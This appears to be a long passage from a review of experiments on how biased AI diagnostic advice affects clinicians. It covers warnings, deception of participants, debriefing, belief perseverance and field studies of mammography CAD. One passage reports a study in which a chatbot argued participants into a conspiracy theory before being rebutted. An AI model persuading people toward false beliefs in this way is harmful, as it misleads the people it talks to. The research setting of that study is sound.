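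A correct accuracy figure can still mislead people when the advice is biased. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time for most patients but only 45% of the time for a group that makes up a tenth of them. Its overall accuracy is 90%. A clinician who is right 73% of the time and knows only the overall figure would expect the tool to be right in 77% of disagreements. In disagreements about patients in the affected group, the tool would be right 23% of the time.

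### What participants need to know

*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) turns this reasoning into a general test. Researchers can call a decision flawed only if a perfectly rational person could have found a better one from the information participants received. For example, someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has not made a mistake, even if the day stays dry.

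| What participants need to know | What this could mean in a diagnostic experiment |
|---|---|
| The possible states of the world and the possible answers | The patient has pneumonia, heart failure or both, and the participant may choose any of these |
| How the researchers will score each answer | Whether missing a disease costs more than a false alarm |
| How the evidence relates to the truth | How common each disease is, and how often the tool is right |

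Researchers should also score the answers by the same rule they use to reward participants. If they pay a flat fee but count a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm, participants cannot know that they should be more cautious about missing cancer. Researchers should then compare participants' scores with the best score the evidence allowed, which is usually below 100%.

Few experiments meet these conditions. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which involved decisions they could judge in this way. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten gave participants enough information in at least one experimental condition. Some studies gave participants enough information, but it was inaccurate, most often because the model's accuracy in the experiment differed from the figure participants were given.

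Hullman and colleagues argue that clinicians need all this information even if they already know how common diseases are and which findings matter. Without it, they say, researchers are also testing whether participants' beliefs match the cases the researchers happened to choose. For example, an emergency doctor who sees heart failure every day may do badly in an experiment where it is rare, with or without biased advice.

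Researchers can still measure the effect of advice when participants don't know it is biased. If they assign the advice at random, as Adam and colleagues did with their deliberately biased model, a difference between groups shows that the advice changed people's decisions, but not that those people reasoned badly. The remedy depends on why clinicians follow bad advice. If they were told that the tool is excellent, the hospital should correct what it tells them. If they knew about its flaws and followed it anyway, the hospital may need to change the software or the way they work.

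### What clinics know about their tools

Experimenters can defend hiding the bias by pointing out that clinics don't know their tools' biases either. A doctor whose software underestimates heart disease in women usually isn't told. If experimenters told participants which patients the advice was wrong about, they would mainly be testing whether people can follow an instruction.

This is a good defence of hiding the bias from participants when nobody in the clinic has discovered it. Most of Jabbour's participants did not know that AI models could be biased, and they may have been typical. But a hospital can learn things that participants in a short experiment cannot. It might test the tool on its own past patients and find that it does badly for those over 80. Staff might learn about the problem in training, or a colleague might mention at handover that the software keeps diagnosing pneumonia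 in very old patients.

How much these sources help depends on how detailed they are. A validation report with separate figures for men and women could reveal the bias, but one that gives only overall accuracy would leave clinicians about as unaware of it as uninformed participants. General training may help less, since planted errors still misled the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. A colleague could give a more specific warning, but only after someone has noticed the pattern.

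The defence will also weaken once the EU's AI Act requires providers to help users understand a tool's limits. Experiments whose participants know nothing about the tool will then resemble European clinics less closely.

Overstating the model's accuracy needs a different defence. Rastogi and colleagues argue that a gap between stated and actual accuracy is realistic because a model can do worse on new cases than on those used to develop it. A hospital could well buy a tool that was 85% accurate elsewhere and find it 70% accurate on its own patients. But this kind of drop explains little of the gap in their final task. Without the eight reversed predictions, the model would have been right in 29 of the 36 cases, or 81%, close to the stated figure.

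### Experiments on warnings

Vicente and Matute tested what happens when people know more about the risk of error. In three experiments, they used their tissue task with an AI that was wrong in 10 of 60 cases, or about 17%.

In the first experiment, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments, conducted online, used a more general warning that AI systems can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. The table shows how often participants misclassified the samples that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

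| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people online) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
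| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning, but no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error reduces the bias people acquire from an AI. Their second experiment supports this best, because the warned group made significantly fewer errors overall. In the first experiment, students who had read about the 20% error rate differed significantly from uninformed students only in the second half of the phase with AI, so the difference after the AI was turned off could be due to chance.

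In the third experiment, the warning made little difference while the AI was on. Warned participants still made about eight times as many errors as people without AI. After the AI was turned off, the warned group no longer differed significantly from the people who had worked without AI throughout, and Vicente and Matute take this as a sign that the warning protected them. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so the warning may have protected them only slightly.

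In the first two experiments, the warnings also made no clear difference to how people classified the ambiguous samples, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells. People who have used the AI may therefore still carry its bias over to borderline cases, even if a warning helps them with clearer ones.

Many participants noticed that the AI made mistakes even though no one had warned them. In the second experiment, about 82% of the unwarned group reported afterwards that they had noticed errors. In the first, students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, slightly more often than it really was. People working alone on this task are usually right at least 94% of the time. By the students' estimate, the AI would have been right in fewer than one in five disagreements, so they should have kept their own answers. They gave this estimate only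 at the end and may have thought the AI was more accurate earlier, but hiding the bias from them does not fully excuse their errors.

Experiments without a warning, including most of those described so far, therefore measure how biased advice affects people who know little about the tool. They probably overstate the effect on clinicians who have just read a good warning. The size of the overstatement is unknown because the warnings' effects varied so much, reducing errors made with the AI on by more than half in the first experiment and by less than a tenth in the third. The third experiment gives little reason to expect that a general warning would eliminate the problem.

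A clinic's warning could work better than these if it named the patients for whom the tool is unreliable, which none of the warnings did. It could also work worse, because participants read theirs just before starting, whereas a doctor may have heard about a tool's weaknesses in a training session months earlier. Warnings can also backfire. Vicente and Matute describe a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people became less likely to trust a fair model after reading that it might be biased.

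### Suspicion

Participants may suspect that the AI is fake or that some of its advice is deliberately wrong. Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, gives the example of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which actors gave obviously wrong answers to see whether the real participants would go along. Participants who suspected a deception conformed less. If suspicious clinicians likewise reject more of a machine's advice, an experiment will understate how much clinicians over-rely on a tool they believe is genuine.

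Suppose 30 of 100 participants are suspicious and accept 10% of the wrong advice, while the other 70 accept 50%. The average is 38%. Dropping the suspicious participants would raise it to 50%, but this could overstate over-reliance in a clinic if suspicious people are also more careful at work. Researchers who know which participants were suspicious can report the result with and without them.

Researchers need to ask participants whether they suspected the deception before revealing it, since people may afterwards believe they had known all along. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of a game in which an AI impersonated a person, did this in interviews. A similar question in an experiment on clinical advice would show how many participants doubted that the AI was real.

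Experimental economists largely avoid the problem by not lying to participants. No law forbids deception, but researchers who break the norm can expect trouble publishing their work. Collins gives two reasons for the norm. Suspicion can change behaviour in the experiment itself, and people who learn that one researcher lied to them may distrust the next. The second matters particularly on online platforms, where the same people take part in many studies. Vicente and Matute excluded people who had taken part in their own laboratory's earlier experiments, but some participants could still have been deceived in other studies.

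The evidence that deceiving participants does lasting damage is mixed. In *The Costs of Deception*, Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) reviewed psychology research and concluded that being deceived makes people suspicious and probably changes the decisions of a considerable number of them, but they found little evidence that deception also damages researchers' wider reputation. In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Jamison, Karlan and Schechter deceived some participants, told them so, and invited them to a later experiment. The deception affected both who came back and how they behaved.

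### Alternatives to deception

Experimenters can avoid inventing an AI by training a real model with a known bias, as von Felten and colleagues did with their dengue-heavy data. They can also withhold information from the model. In their second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues trained a model without three facts that participants could see, including how many hours each student studied, so the model had a real weakness that participants could correct. Collins points out that large language models have made it much easier to build a working AI for an experiment.

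Using a real model gives researchers less control, because it may seldom make the errors they want to study. They can run it on many cases beforehand and select those where it fails, but its accuracy in the experiment will then be lower than its accuracy in general. To avoid misleading participants, they would have to tell them the model's accuracy on the selected cases or say that an unusual number of the cases are difficult.

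Experimenters can also withhold information without saying anything false. They might tell participants that the advice contains errors and that they will not reveal how many. This would probably put participants on their guard, so it might not suit a study of people who expect a reliable tool. True statements can also mislead. Collins discusses an experiment by Jennifer Logg and colleagues, who told participants that an algorithm had produced an estimate. The algorithm had only averaged other people's guesses, so the description was accurate, but many people would have imagined something more sophisticated.

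Researchers could also ask participants in advance whether they agree to be misled. The consent form would explain that some statements in the study may be false and that the researchers will correct them afterwards. Ethicists call this authorised deception. It preserves people's right to refuse, but it could make them suspicious of everything they read. Researchers could measure that effect by giving a random half of participants the usual consent form and comparing how often each half follows the advice.

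*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) misled participants about whether an AI was supporting them and let them withdraw their consent once they knew the truth. This avoids warning participants beforehand and still lets them decide whether their data is used, but only after they have been deceived.

Researchers who hide a bias can make their results easier to interpret by asking participants, just before the final task, how often they expect the tool to be right. They could then use Bayes' rule to check whether following the advice was reasonable given that belief. A clinician who expected 95% accuracy and one who expected 60% might accept the same wrong diagnosis, but only the first might have had a good reason to.

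## Telling participants afterwards that the advice was biased

Researchers who mislead participants normally owe them a debriefing, in which they explain what they hid or misstated and why, and try to correct any false ideas the experiment has left behind. After an experiment on biased advice, participants may also have picked up a habit of making the machine's errors. A doctor who has spent an hour with a tool that overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80 shouldn't go on to do the same on the ward.

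A debriefing may not remove the habit a doctor picked up from the biased advice. It can also discourage the doctor from using accurate tools, or lead them to warn colleagues who have yet to take part. Few researchers have studied debriefing after biased clinical advice, so most of the evidence comes from work on false news, false memories and persuasive chatbots.

### What the rules require

The ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA) allows deception only if a study is valuable enough to justify it and no effective alternative is feasible. Under standard 8.07, psychologists must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when each participant finishes and at the latest when data collection ends, and must let participants withdraw their data. Standard 8.08 requires them to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know participants have. They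 may delay or withhold information for scientific or humane reasons, but must then try to reduce the risk of harm.

The APA is revising the code. A December 2024 draft keeps these duties and adds that participants should be able to learn about the research's potential effects on them, which could include learning to repeat a machine's errors. The revision was still a draft when the association advertised an August 2026 session on it in *Ethics Committee Presents*.

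*Protection of Human Subjects* (eCFR, 2017) sets out the US federal rules for research with people that federal agencies conduct or support. Section 46.104(d)(3) exempts "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree to them in advance. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must also be unlikely to do significant lasting harm, and the researchers must have no reason to expect that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing.

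If researchers deceive people about the nature or purposes of the study, the exemption applies only to participants who agreed beforehand to be unaware or misled, and it does not mention debriefing. SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), from a federal advisory committee, explains the exemption by the low risk of harm and the respect that advance agreement shows for people's autonomy.

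An experiment on biased advice might not qualify even with such an agreement. Clinicians could well be embarrassed to learn that they had followed racist recommendations, and if they tended to keep repeating the machine's errors, that could count as lasting harm.

### What experimenters report

Only some researchers who study machine advice report debriefing their participants. Lyell and colleagues debriefed their medical students. Festor and colleagues told all their intensive care physicians that the AI's recommendations were synthetic. In the methods sections of their 2026 paper, Vicente and Matute describe each experiment up to the final questions about trust in AI but do not mention a debriefing, although they may have held one.

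*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) studied how a biased AI writing assistant shifted people's opinions. The researchers thought the shift was probably temporary, but they later invited participants by private message to a paid task that explained the experiment and linked to a balanced overview of the arguments about social media. The 1,469 people who completed the task spent a median of 109 seconds on it.

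Even when researchers report a debriefing, it may have been too general to correct what participants learned. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, cite a review of six years of papers on misinformation. In fewer than a quarter of those papers, the researchers reported debriefing participants about the specific false claims they had seen.

### Whether a debriefing undoes the effect

In 1975 the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard showed that a false impression can outlast the evidence for it. They asked people to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them good or bad scores at random. They then explained that the scores were invented. People who had received good scores still rated their own ability higher than those who had received bad scores.

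People can go on believing something after learning that the evidence for it was false, which psychologists call belief perseverance. One explanation is that people think of reasons for a result, such as a talent for reading emotions to explain a high test score, and still believe those reasons after they learn that the result was false. A doctor who saw an AI repeatedly diagnose pneumonia in very old patients might likewise have thought of medical reasons for it. Some of those reasons could be true, and the doctor would still have them after learning that the AI was biased.

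In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues also explained belief perseverance to some participants. This explanation, which they called process debriefing, generally removed people's false impressions of themselves. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* tested related methods on people who had read about an invented study. It reports that awareness training helped, as did giving people three arguments for the opposite conclusion and time to think of more.

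A standard debriefing is usually much less thorough than this. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, tested the kind that US university ethics boards typically require. They showed people misinformation about COVID-19 and debriefed them, at random, either before or after asking about vaccination. Vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher among those not yet debriefed than among people who saw no misinformation, and 8.4 points higher among those already debriefed. The 5.9-point difference was not statistically significant, and its standard error was 3.6 points, so the debriefing could have done nothing or removed most of the misinformation's effect.

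Standard debriefings worked more consistently for harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the Northern and Southern Hemispheres. Clayton and colleagues suggest that corrections fail more often when people already hold strong beliefs. A debriefing may therefore work better after a task about an invented disease than after one about race and violence.

Clayton and colleagues also designed a stronger debriefing. Right after answering the study's questions, participants read a detailed fact-check and had to click a button affirming that they had seen false information for research. In two studies, with 2,789 and 1,983 people, this improved the accuracy of beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect. But people who have just affirmed that a claim is false may feel obliged to answer consistently.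 Clayton and colleagues want future researchers to test whether the change is sincere and lasting.

A correction might also wear off if people forget it but remember the original claim. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. Greene and Murphy looked for it in 1,547 people who had read invented news about COVID-19, such as a story that coffee protects against severe symptoms. The debriefing had told them which stories were false and why. A week later, they rated the false stories they had seen at 18.9 out of 100 for truthfulness, slightly below the 22.1 they gave to false stories they had not seen.

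The correction apparently lasted, but Greene and Murphy debriefed every participant, so they could not tell how much of the belief would have faded without debriefing. Even after a second debriefing at the end of the follow-up, 22% of participants still believed a false story about the makers of a contact-tracing app.

Debriefing can correct false beliefs even about people's own lives. In *Unringing the bell* (2024), a study of false memories, 52% of participants believed that an invented event had happened before the debriefing, 7% just after it and 8% three days later. Memories can be harder to remove than beliefs. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (2012), doctored videos convinced people that they had performed actions they had not. Debriefing removed the beliefs but only partly removed the memories.

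The most encouraging result with AI comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In its first experiment, a chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about, and raised their average belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. Participants then read that the chatbot might have used false information, and talked to a second chatbot that rebutted its claims one by one. Average belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Everyone the first chatbot had misled received both the notice and the conversation, so the experiment cannot show whether the notice alone would have been enough. The researchers also measured belief only once after the correction, straight away.

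People may accept a correction without changing a decision they have already made. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book with an AI's help and then learned which books were sponsored. The share who kept their choice fell by only 1.2 percentage points in one condition and 3.2 in another. Some may have kept the book because they liked it, but the result is a reason to test what participants do after a debriefing as well as what they believe.

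### Correcting a learned habit

Most of these debriefings corrected a false claim, such as the claim that coffee protects against COVID-19. Someone who has worked with a biased diagnostic tool may instead have learned a way of classifying patients, and could apply it without thinking of any claim.

Suppose a doctor used to diagnose pneumonia when the signs made it at least 50% likely but, after working with a biased tool, does so at 35% for patients over 80. A debriefing can explain that the tool overdiagnosed pneumonia in this group, but the doctor may not know how far the threshold has moved. The doctor could then keep overdiagnosing pneumonia, or overcorrect and start to miss it. Practice on borderline cases, with the correct diagnosis given after each answer, would show the doctor how much to correct.

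Participants in Vicente and Matute's tissue experiments already knew much of what they would have learned from a simple debriefing, including the correct rule, but many still followed the AI's errors.

Participants had practised beforehand, but on only 12 samples, two of which were of the kind the AI later got wrong. They then saw ten samples of that kind with the wrong label. A debriefing could show them at least ten with the correct label. It should also include ambiguous samples, since the inherited bias had spread to those. It is uncertain whether this would work, because practice before the AI's advice did not prevent the bias and researchers have not tested practice afterwards.

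### Trust in accurate tools

Festor and colleagues said they told physicians that the AI's advice was synthetic to avoid biasing their opinions of AI systems they might use in future. Physicians who had just seen an AI recommend dangerous doses could otherwise have concluded that such systems were unsafe.

According to the review *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), people who have seen an AI make a mistake may turn to a human adviser instead, even if the AI is usually better. Learning about bias can have a similar effect. In *GLEaN* (2026), a study of ways to explain bias in image-generating AI to the public, people trusted AI outputs less after seeing information about the bias, whichever of two formats they saw.

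Some loss of trust may be appropriate. Most clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased. A debriefing could teach them this, but it could also make them suspicious of good advice. Suppose a clinician disagrees with an accurate tool in 100 cases, and the tool is right in 70 of them and the clinician in 30. A clinician who accepts 80% of the tool's correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones will make 71 correct decisions. If a debriefing reduces these rates to 50% and 30%, the clinician will accept fewer wrong answers but make only 56 correct decisions.

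Greene and Murphy found that suspicion spread in a similar way. A week after the debriefing, their participants were less likely to believe false stories they had not seen before or to report false memories of them. But participants' measured ability to tell memories of true stories from memories of false ones did not improve overall.

To limit the damage to trust, researchers can be specific about what went wrong. If they wrote the advice themselves, they can say that no real AI made these errors. If they trained a real model to be biased, they can say which patients it was wrong about and explain how they produced the bias. They should not suggest that real tools are free of such errors.

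### Asking before telling

Hindsight bias is the feeling of having known something all along. A participant who has just learned that the AI was wrong about women with heart disease may sincerely remember finding those recommendations odd, even if they did not at the time.

Suppose 40 of 100 participants noticed the bias during the task. If half of the other 60 come to believe that they had noticed it too, 70 will report after the debriefing that they noticed it. The researchers might conclude that most participants saw the bias and followed the advice anyway, when most had missed it.

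Researchers therefore need to ask about both the bias and any suspicion before the debriefing. Vicente and Matute asked about the bias right after the classification task, and 93% of the participants they had warned in their second experiment reported detecting errors. Questions can also give hints, so it is safer to ask an open question first, such as what participants thought of the advice, and then ask whether they saw any errors.

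Trust also changes after disclosure. A participant who rates the AI low after a debriefing may be reacting to its errors, to the researchers' deception or to the embarrassment of having been fooled. Costello and colleagues measured trust before their debriefing. In their first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people whom the chatbot had argued into a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 among those it had argued out of one. They would probably have missed this if they had revealed the deception first.

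Even partial disclosure can affect answers. Before asking people how truthful each news story was, Greene and Murphy told them that some of the stories might be untrue. The answers may therefore understate how much people believed the stories on first reading.

### Word of mouth

Experimenters often recruit clinicians from one place, and clinicians talk to each other. Festor and colleagues, for example, advertised their experiment to a local hospital trust. A physician who learns after taking part that some of the advice was deliberately dangerous may tell a colleague who has yet to take part.

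Suppose researchers test 40 physicians from one department and debrief each one immediately. The first 20 accept 50% of the wrong advice. Of the other 20, eight have heard that the advice is biased and accept 10%, while 12 have not and accept 50%. The average for the later group is 34%. If the later group had used a different version of the software, that version would seem to reduce acceptance of wrong advice by 16 percentage points, even if it made no difference. Assigning versions at random throughout the study would prevent this false difference, but the overall estimate of how often physicians accept wrong advice would still be too low.

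A simple way to keep participants from warning each other is to debrief them only after everyone has taken part, which the APA's code permits, but the delay can be hard on participants. *Principle H*, a text on research ethics from Athabasca University, describes an experiment in which a supposed stranger tried to entice children in a schoolyard. The researchers postponed the debriefing until they had tested every child, partly so that the children could not warn each other. *Principle H* argues that they should have debriefed each child immediately, because a few may have been anxious all morning.

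Clinicians are less likely to be frightened, but they return to their patients. If a task involved a real disease and researchers waited several weeks to explain the deception, clinicians could apply what they had learned from the biased tool in the meantime. Researchers could give them the correct diagnoses at once and explain the deception later, so that participants would know some advice had been wrong but not that the errors were deliberate. Researchers could also test a whole department within a few days, ask people not to discuss the study, and ask each new participant what they had heard about it.

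Collins (2025), in *The AI that wasn't*, points out that people often learn from a debriefing that researchers deceived them. Online participants can then carry suspicion into later studies, so an honest debriefing can make those studies harder to interpret, even in other laboratories.

### Withdrawn data

Participants who learn they were deceived may want to withdraw their data, and those who followed wrong advice most often may have the strongest reason to do so. Suppose 20 of 100 clinicians accept 80% of the wrong advice and the other 80 accept 20%. The average acceptance rate is 32%. If half of the first group withdraw, the average falls to about 27%. If all 20 withdraw, it falls to 20%.

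Withdrawals can also distort a comparison between groups. Clinicians who received biased advice have more reason to withdraw, out of embarrassment, than those who worked without advice. If they do, their group would lose many of its worst decisions and look more like the group without advice.

Greene and Murphy debriefed participants and then asked them to consent again to the use of their data. There is little evidence on whether the most misled people are more likely to refuse. In *Unringing the bell*, people who had formed false beliefs or memories were about as likely as others to complete a follow-up three days later. That is mildly reassuring, but people willing to complete a second questionnaire might still withdraw data they find humiliating.

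Researchers can respect withdrawals and still show how much they might affect the results by reporting how many people withdrew from each group. In the example where ten people withdrew, the remaining 90 accepted about 27% of the wrong advice. If the missing ten had accepted none of it, the average for all 100 would be 24%, and if they had accepted all of it, 34%. The true figure of 32% lies within that range. Researchers could also ask participants whether they want to withdraw their data before showing them their own results. They would still have to explain the deception fully first, and participants who asked for their results would need to see them before deciding.

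### Telling clinicians that they followed a discriminatory tool

Learning that one has accepted a wrong diagnosis is unpleasant. Learning that one has called the police more readily for African-American men is probably worse, because many clinicians regard equal treatment as part of their professional identity. Some participants may be distressed, and others may reject the finding by blaming the artificial task. The experiments described here did not measure these reactions.

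Researchers should be careful not to accuse individuals of more than the data show. Each participant in the crisis hotline experiment by Adam and colleagues read only eight calls. If someone called the police for two of four African-American men and one of four white men, the difference would be a single call. It could easily be due to the emergencies, since the African-American and white men that participant read about were in different situations. The experiment can show that biased advice changed a group's decisions, but not that any one participant discriminated.

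Telling participants that the experiment is partly to blame for their decisions would be accurate as well as kind. The researchers could also explain that they built the tool to be biased and that many experienced clinicians follow wrong advice. But the debriefing should not be so comforting that participants conclude they have nothing to learn. A clinician who objects that real triage is different has a point, and the researchers can concede it while still asking the clinician to practise on the affected cases.

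Under standard 8.08, psychologists must try to minimise any harm that they know their procedures have caused. They are more likely to learn of harm if they ask participants about it. The researchers who debriefed users of the biased writing assistant invited open comments and received them from 839 people. For clinicians, a private conversation would be better than a form, and a second contact a few days later could reach those who became upset only after thinking it over.

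### How to test a debriefing

No published study of AI advice seems to have randomly assigned people to different debriefings and then measured their unassisted decisions and trust both immediately and weeks later. Clayton and colleagues randomised the form of the debriefing, but their participants had not received AI advice and were not followed up. Costello and colleagues studied AI persuasion, but gave everyone the AI had misled the same correction and measured the result only once.

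A test could use Vicente and Matute's tissue task or a similar one with real diseases. The researchers would randomly assign participants to five groups.

| Group | Advice during the task | What participants receive before the first test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nothing |
| 2 | Biased | Nothing yet |
| 3 | Biased | A statement that the advice was biased, naming the affected cases |
| 4 | Biased | The same statement, and an explanation of why the bias may persist |
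| 5 | Biased | The statement, the explanation, and practice with correct answers |

Before any debriefing, everyone would say what they had noticed and how much they trusted the tool. In the first test, they would classify new cases, including affected, unaffected and borderline ones, without advice. They would then work with an accurate tool, so the researchers could see whether the debriefing had made them reject good advice. Group 2 would receive the full debriefing immediately afterwards, so nobody would leave uncorrected.

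Everyone would repeat the test about a month later. Group 2 would have been corrected by then, so it could no longer serve as an uncorrected comparison, but groups 3, 4 and 5 could still be compared with people who had never seen the biased advice. After this second test, groups 3 and 4 would receive whatever their debriefing had left out.

An experiment comparing two debriefings would have to be large. In the third experiment in Vicente and Matute (2026), unwarned participants misclassified 24% of the affected samples after the AI was turned off, against 6% for people who never had its advice. Suppose one debriefing removed all of this difference of 18 percentage points and another removed half. Error rates in these experiments varied between people with a standard deviation of roughly 35 points, so researchers would need about 240 people per group, almost as many as in the whole third experiment,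 for an 80% chance of detecting the nine-point difference between the debriefings.

Few hospitals could supply so many clinicians. Researchers could first compare all the debriefings online, then test the best one against a simple statement with clinicians from several hospitals. They could also reduce the number of participants they need by accounting for how often each person followed the AI's errors before the debriefing, since people who never followed them have little to unlearn.

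## What studies of working clinics have found

Researchers who study clinicians treating real patients with their hospital's own software avoid most of the artificial conditions of an experiment and usually have no deception to explain afterwards. But the best-known studies of this kind did not measure how often clinicians follow biased advice. Most measured something only loosely related, such as how many cancers a clinic found.

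### Why field evidence is hard to read

Researchers often don't know what the right decision was. In breast screening, they commonly count a cancer as missed if doctors diagnose it within a year of a clear mammogram. If a tumour isn't found for two years, they count the clear result as correct, along with any software output that supported it.

Wrong advice is also rare in a clinic. Suppose a tool makes 20,000 recommendations a year and 2% of them, or 400, are wrong. If researchers can establish the correct answer in only one case in ten, they can study 40 of those errors. If a quarter of the errors come from a bias against one group of patients, researchers have ten cases in which to study that bias.

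Clinicians also choose when to consult a tool. Suppose doctors get 90% of easy cases right on their own and use the tool only for hard ones, where it raises their accuracy from 50% to 60%. In the hospital's records, accuracy would be 60% with the tool and 90% without it, so the tool would seem to do harm.

A log of rejected recommendations records that a doctor overrode the software, but not whether the doctor or the software was right. A doctor who rejected a random 5% of recommendations would look as vigilant as one who rejected exactly the 5% that were wrong.

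### The same mammograms in the laboratory and the clinic

Breast screening allows an unusually direct comparison of the two settings, because a radiologist can read the same mammogram again months or years later.

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to read mammograms in a laboratory, including some that each had already read for real patients. The researchers compared the laboratory recommendations with the original decisions about which women to recall for further tests. In the clinic, the radiologists did significantly better on average and differed less from one another. If the same holds for decisions made with machine advice, experiments underestimate how well clinicians perform in practice.

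A later comparison points the other way. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the ordinary work of a screening service at a large hospital. They gave each case a fictitious name and added the cases slowly, over nine months, so that cancer remained rare, rising from about 0.3% of the mammograms to about 1%. Each case was read by one of the service's fourteen radiologists. Nine months after the last case, six of the fourteen read all 100 in a laboratory in about three hours.

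The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in the clinic, but an average of 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), but that difference could be due to chance.

Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses mainly to rarity. People who seldom find something become less willing to report it and stop looking sooner. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a laboratory experiment that supports this, in which volunteers searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and about 40% when only one bag in 50 did.

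Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gur's radiologists did better in the clinic, where cancer was presumably also rare. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, suggest that software was the reason. Gur's radiologists had computer-aided detection in the clinic but not in the laboratory. The studies also measured different things, since Gur and colleagues judged performance on healthy women as well as those with cancer, while the main finding of Evans and colleagues concerns missed cancers. The clinical figure from Evans and colleagues rests on 50 readings, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%.

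Soh and colleagues tried to remove such differences by giving readers the same information in both settings. Ten Australian screening readers each reread up to 200 examinations from their own past work, and they tended to do better in the test than they originally had. But the team had chosen the examinations by their original outcome, and in most sets the reader had originally missed about half of the cancers. A second look would probably find some of those even if the setting made no difference, so the improvement is weak evidence that people try harder in a test.

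Their more useful result is that readers' test decisions agreed with their clinical ones at 0.72 or 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. When another group of readers took the same test twice, their two sets of decisions agreed at 0.77. Testing readers outside the clinic therefore made their decisions only slightly less consistent than usual, as long as they could see each woman's earlier mammograms. Without those, agreement between test and clinical decisions fell to 0.69.

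A test can measure a group's performance fairly well but be a poor guide to how each member performs. In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance*, Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) gave 83 US radiologists one of four sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them later read a fifth set. The radiologists found about the same share of the cancers as the original readers had found in practice. But their ranking by test score matched their clinical record only weakly or moderately. The correlation for finding cancer was 0.46 on sets with 15 cancers, many of them hard to see, and close to zero on sets with 30 cancers.

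A hospital therefore couldn't safely use one test session with wrong advice to identify the radiologists who need watching. The result also gives experimenters a reason to include fewer and subtler errors, although Miglioretti and colleagues studied missed cancers, not responses to a machine.

### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, is software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to examine. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and early research suggested it would find many more cancers.

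Brem, Baum and colleagues (2003), in *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection*, predicted that the software would raise radiologists' sensitivity, the share of cancers they detect, by 21.2%. Radiologists reviewed earlier mammograms from 377 women later diagnosed with cancer. The original readers had called these mammograms normal or benign, but the team estimated that 123 had shown enough to justify more tests. They counted these as 123 misses alongside 377 detections, which gives a sensitivity of 75.4% (377 of 500). The software marked 80 of the 123, and counting those as detections too raised the figure to 91.4%.

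This calculation assumes that a radiologist would act on every correct mark and would miss no cancers because of the software. If radiologists instead acted on a quarter of the 80 marks, and overlooked 5% of the 377 cancers because no mark appeared on them, they would find 20 more cancers but miss 19 others. Sensitivity would then be 75.6%, almost unchanged.

Some early results from real clinics were also good. According to AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can’t escape CAD-enhanced mammography*, a breast centre in Texas found 20% more cancers with CAD in a one-year study of 12,860 women, with no harmful effect on how many it recalled. In many such studies, the radiologist recorded a reading without the software and then immediately looked again with it. That design shows what the software's marks add to a completed reading, but not whether radiologists read less carefully when they know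 the software will be there from the start.

The larger comparisons were disappointing. *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (NIH, 2007) describes a study by Joshua Fenton and colleagues of 429,345 mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which had introduced CAD. Facilities recalled 32% more women and biopsied 20% more when they used CAD, with no clear improvement in early detection. The software made about 2,000 false marks for each real cancer it marked. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) reports that a second study by Fenton's team, of 1.6 million mammograms, again found more false alarms with CAD and about the same sensitivity for invasive cancer.

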